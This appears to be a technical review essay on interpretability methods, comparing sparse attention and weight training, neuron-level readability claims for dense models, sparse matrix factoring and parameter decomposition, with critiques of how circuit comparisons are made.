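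The reduction in heads is better evidence than the reduction in links, though smaller. Training penalised links directly and left the model with hundreds of times fewer, so its circuits were almost bound to contain fewer too. Training did not directly penalise the number of heads. However, some heads in the sparse model are almost entirely inactive, and the search can leave them out without hurting performance. The paper's abstract says that circuits also contain fewer MLPs, but the circuit comparisons count only heads and links.

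Each circuit in the main comparison also explains just one prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues required the same nodes to work across a whole task. Ranking the heads and links over many prompts gave broadly similar results. But Gao and colleagues found that ranking is a crude way to search, so a better search might find a circuit with fewer than 61 heads in the original GPT-2.

The only evidence for faithfulness is that the selected parts preserve 90% of the preference when everything else is frozen. Draye and colleagues don't report deleting the circuit to see whether the model fails the task, and they don't use causal scrubbing. For each model, they tried freezing parts at zero and at their average values, and reported whichever gave smaller circuits. Drori's experiments show that a circuit can pass this kind of test and still work differently inside the full model.

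Sparse training also changed which parts of GPT-2 were most important. About 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after training. For individual links, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganisation as intended, which is fair if people go on to use the sparse model, but its circuits would be a poor guide to the original model.

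### What passes along a link

Barez and colleagues trace the dispute over whether attention patterns explain what a model does back to 2019. Gates settle part of it, because a closed gate lets no information through, while a small share of attention in an ordinary head may still carry something important. An open gate shows only that information could have passed through.

The method also leaves the weights dense. The penalty sets none of the roughly 57 million weights in GPT-2's MLPs or the roughly 28 million in its attention heads to zero. Even a head that links a single pair of tokens passes on 64 numbers, each calculated from all 768 channels of the residual stream. With fewer links available, training may also pack more into each one, as seemed to happen with nodes in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Draye and colleagues did not measure this.

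They studied the contents of links with *cross-layer transcoders*, added networks that approximate the MLPs' outputs as sums of features, most of which are inactive on any one token. The features scored above 80% for both versions of GPT-2 on a standard measure of how much of the computation they capture, so there is no sign that sparse attention made the MLPs much harder to approximate.

On ten prompts, Draye and colleagues measured which attention links carried the influence of one feature on another. They needed 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of that influence in the sparse model. Because shut links have no effect, analyzing each prompt also took minutes instead of hours, which is useful even if the circuits aren't simpler in any deeper sense.

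In one example, the model completes *The opposite of "large" is "* with "small". Five heads carry 80% of the direct influence from features at "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. All five read from "large" and write to the last token. Draye and colleagues examined why the heads make this connection and found that the queries at the last token depend mainly on features they label "brackets", while the keys at "large" depend on features for size and opposition.

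The circuit shows where the model attends to find the answer, but the feature labels are less clear. The sample texts for the "brackets" features mostly show words inside quotation marks, which would fit the prompt better than brackets. One feature in the "opposite" group fires on "wider" in phrases such as "the wider region", and one in the "large" group fires on "full". Draye and colleagues say that the heads convert the representation of "large" into that of "small", but they don't explain how the heads' weights do so.

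### Equal loss and lost abilities

The strongest reason to believe that performance fell only slightly is that next-token prediction draws on almost everything a language model can do. If sparse attention had damaged grammar or common factual knowledge, the loss would have risen and the sparsity penalty would have eased. Draye and colleagues also report that the sparse OLMo scored close to the original on a range of standard benchmarks.

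But the limit applies to the average loss. A rise of 0.04 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that 99% of tokens were unaffected while the loss on the other 1% rose by 4. A rise of 4 would cut the probability of the correct token to about 1/55 of its former value, so an ability needed on 1 token in 100 could almost disappear without breaking the limit. Encouraging the model to imitate the original makes this less likely, but imitation is also measured as an average. Pruned image networks lost accuracy unevenly in this way.

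The damage would probably fall mostly on abilities that combine information from many tokens but matter only occasionally, because training shuts the links that add the most sparsity for the least loss. The loss limit also did not protect abilities that need longer passages than those used in training. The training passages were 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, although the original models can read 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

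Draye and colleagues partly addressed this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reads up to 8,192 tokens. They trained a sparse and a dense version on the same 5 billion tokens, a fairer comparison than the one for GPT-2. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links and had a similar loss. On two tests of finding information hidden in a long text, it scored 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense version.

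These results make a general loss of long-range ability less likely, though Draye and colleagues call them preliminary. The task of finding one hidden fact also suits sparse attention, because the answer is in one place and a few links can fetch it. At this length, 0.4% still leaves each head with about 16 links per token on average, many more than in GPT-2. A harder test would require the model to count how often something occurs or to weigh evidence scattered through a document. Comparing losses token by token would also show whether the damage was concentrated, without any new training.

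Draye and colleagues say they did not thoroughly study larger models or tasks that need very dense or long-range attention. They leave open whether training with sparse attention from the start would produce different or simpler circuits. They suggest combining their method with sparse weights, which would reduce the connections that the gates do not affect.

The penalties on weights and on attention links could sometimes conflict. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model counted brackets by averaging over all the tokens so far. That takes very few weights, but at the hundredth token it uses 100 links, the most a head can have there. A penalty on links would push the model towards attending only to the brackets, and picking them out could require more weights.

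## Reading dense networks without a sparsity penalty

A sparsity penalty is worth the loss in performance only if ordinary dense networks are much harder to explain than sparse ones. For years the evidence suggested they were, because researchers could understand few of their neurons. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that the field misread this evidence and that people can now understand most neurons in modern models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote some of the research he now disputes.

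### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks the two share a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. The V-shape description is better because the label "cats and cars" would not have predicted those responses. But Cammarata revised his essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars. Later layers therefore need other neurons to determine whether the V belongs to an animal or a vehicle.

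His general explanation for such neurons is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. A passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything* describes another neuron that fired on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed more "pr" words.

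Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis predicts instead that a network short of neurons will use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after architectural changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same. If other researchers confirm this, ordinary design changes can make an image network's neurons readable without a sparsity penalty.

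### What the 90% counts

The main numbers for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron *poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. In older models that use GeLU, a neuron's negative values stay close to zero, so only the positive ones matter much. A neuron in Qwen multiplies two numbers, a gate that never goes far below zero and a second number that can have either sign. Its activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, with opposite effects on the residual stream.

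Counting poles can make neurons look simpler than they are. A neuron that was positive on recipes and negative on tax law would have two unrelated jobs, but only one per pole. The pole count also leaves the share of readable neurons uncertain. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons are affected, depending on how many of those poles belong to the same neuron.

"Main job" has no sharp boundary either. Cammarata writes that the share depends on what one counts as a single thing and on how far into the weak activations one looks. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the same era. It also often detected that "boat" was about to come next. The automated tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs. In small samples he examined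 more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any of these scores as precise.

The best comparison with earlier work uses a single model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, his project found 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the whole increase comes from better tools and a different standard, and it is unclear how much comes from each. As thezvi points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 90% figure also comes from a different model and counts poles instead of neurons.

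### Testing the descriptions

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture. People can disagree about the Titanic neuron because "the Titanic and its era" sounds like one concept, but with enough imagination a person can find a phrase to cover almost any list.

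One way to limit that freedom is to test whether a description predicts what the neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, does this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it. A second model, given the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a random passage rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject.

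In a harder test, the second model predicts the neuron's activation token by token in places where the neuron fires strongly. Substituting these predictions for the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations.

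Tigges and colleagues also count a neuron's functions less subjectively, by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

These results provide less evidence about weak activations, where Elhage and colleagues suspected the remaining superposition in SoLU networks lay. Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little, because ablating the weakest 92.2% raised the loss by only 2.9%. But that is a larger rise than Draye and colleagues allowed when they removed attention links. Tigges and colleagues also didn't ablate a shared expert that is active on every token.

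inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest only 21.5%. However, the largest model has so many more neurons that it kept about twenty times as many. Larger dense models are therefore sparser in proportion but have more active parts to explain.

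A penalty can reduce activity much further. In the models that Cetin and colleagues trained with a mild L1 penalty, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons per layer (about 0.5%) were active on an average token, and accuracy hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues had to keep 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts (7.8%). These figures come from different models and kinds of test, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training for sparse activations still has a substantial effect.

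### Labelled neurons and unexplained connections

A description of when a neuron fires can miss how it affects the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds "John" to the output both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging, but a neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

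Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could recognise the parts involved. They would still have to work out how the parts combine, because labelling the neurons doesn't explain the dense weights between them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably describe only 0.4% to 1.5% of the individual weights they tested in dense models, although many of the others may have effects too small to measure.

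Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace circuits through MLP neurons, which can narrow the search to the neurons that matter for a behaviour. But a list of labelled neurons does not explain how attention heads control which information reaches each token. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable but expects attention to need a different tool.

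Nanda also objects that nobody could guarantee a complete account. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so checking every combination by hand is impossible. Cammarata would presumably reply that understanding accumulates, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He expects this to make a whole network easier to understand than an isolated concept such as deception. That may be right, but he calls it "highly speculative" that studying neurons and circuits directly could be most of what interpretability needs.

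### Factoring a dense matrix into sparse ones

If the edges are the main obstacle, one option is to find a sparser description of the same weights, which can exist even when the weight matrix has no zeros. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain many zeros. This adds a row of units between W's inputs and outputs, each reading from some inputs through A and writing to some outputs through B. A unit that reads from 10 inputs and writes to 10 outputs has 20 edges but can stand in for 100 weights in W.

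The method chooses A and B to

minimise the average squared size of hW − hAB, subject to nonzero entries in A and B ≤ K

where h is the list of activations that reaches the matrix on sample text. Using real activations makes the copy most accurate on the inputs that the model usually receives. Finding the best answer is impractical, so the algorithm improves A while holding B fixed, then improves B while holding A fixed, and repeats. Each time, it keeps only as many nonzero entries as the limit allows. A version that uses no sample text stays closer to the original weights but reproduces the model's behaviour less well when K is small.

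To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the new units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablate the rest. They also run the reverse test by ablating only the chosen units. The tasks include comparing years, matching pronouns and indirect object identification.

The first experiment replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small with sparse factors that had half as many nonzero entries as the original has weights. The loss was close to the original's after a few thousand tokens, whereas methods that train a replacement, such as transcoders, needed about a million. When the replacements had losses within 0.001 of each other, the factored matrix gave circuits with fewer edges on all four tasks. The results were similar for Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Splitting the matrix into two dense factors, which reproduces it exactly, gave circuits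 with more edges, so the sparsity matters as well as the factoring.

Even with fewer edges, the factors can still have a great many. The GPT-2 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, so the factors have about 1.2 million nonzero entries. Yan and colleagues count 9,208 units across the model's twelve matrices of this kind, or about 767 each. If the single-matrix test used a similar number, an average unit has more than 1,500 edges, compared with nine in Gao and colleagues' entire circuit for closing a string.

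The new units are not always easy to label either. Yan and colleagues examined six high-ranking units in a circuit for comparing years, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently.

### The comparison with sparse pretraining

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model they trained using Gao and colleagues' method. Small errors accumulated across the layers, so the team trained the nonzero entries further while keeping the zeros in place.

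| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring alone | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Factoring, then further training | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse pretraining | 2.88 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The factored and sparsely trained models needed circuits of broadly similar size to reach the same performance on comparing years and matching pronouns. Deleting the factored model's circuits hurt performance on all four tasks, but deleting the sparsely trained model's circuits did almost no damage, or even helped, on indirect object identification and completing a program's documentation.

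The factored model reached the same loss as the sparsely trained model using under 1% of the tokens, but that count excludes the text used to train GPT-2. Excluding it is reasonable for someone who already has a dense model to explain, but not for someone choosing how to train a new one. The sparsely trained model saw fewer than 3 billion tokens, so it may never have learned the two tasks on which its circuits failed.

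Yan and colleagues' sparse model also differed from the models that gave Gao and colleagues their best results. About 32% of its weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues switched off activation sparsity. Their experiment therefore tests a mild form of sparse pretraining. The further training changed the factored model's weights, so, like a sparse model bridged to a dense one, it may compute some things differently from the original.

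### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also starts from a finished dense model, but it looks for components that the model uses one at a time or in small groups. It writes the weights as a sum:

W = component 1 + component 2 + component 3 + …

In the version Yan and colleagues tested, each component reads one pattern from the inputs and writes one pattern to the outputs. A selector, trained along with the components, predicts which ones matter for each input. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, and to preserve the model's behavior when it runs on only a few of them. The aim is a short total description of the components used on any one input.

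Suppose a matrix has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and therefore a million weights. Describing a component takes 1,000 numbers for the pattern it reads and 1,000 for the pattern it writes. If the matrix uses ten components to process a sentence, 20,000 numbers describe what it does there, a fiftieth of its million weights. But if the matrix needs 1,000 components in all, describing them takes two million numbers, twice the number of weights. The method can therefore shorten the explanation of a single behaviour while lengthening the explanation of the whole network.

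Goodfire has worked on making parameter decomposition practical for larger models, publishing *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. Balsam has this method in mind for attention.

In Yan and colleagues' tests, the original form of the newer method did not reproduce the model's predictions accurately enough for a fair comparison of circuits. A modified form did, but its circuits needed more edges than those made from sparse factors. But counting edges favours sparse factors, because these factors are built to have few edges, while a component in parameter decomposition can read from every input and write to every output. A component with thousands of edges could still be easy to understand if the pattern it reads has an obvious meaning.

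### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison between a sparsely trained model and a dense one should use models that have the same loss on the same text and can both do the tasks. If the dense model is factored or decomposed, its loss should be measured after the new version replaces the original, because any increase in loss is a drop in performance, just as it is in sparse training. Both sides should also get the same amount of compute. Whether to count the dense model's pretraining depends on whether that model would exist anyway.

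The search for circuits has to be equally thorough for both, with the same prompts, type of ablation, target task loss and number of attempts, and with pruning of individual edges as well as nodes. The circuits should then go through the same faithfulness test on prompts that the search never used. Every edge inside a kept part should count, including those within the replacement units, because a single box in a diagram can contain 1,500 edges.

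Edge counts would still not show which model people understand better. Researchers could test this more directly by giving readers a day with a circuit from each model and asking them to predict where the full model will fail. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit this way to predict mistakes on long lists. Dense models make those mistakes too, so researchers could try to predict them from a dense circuit.
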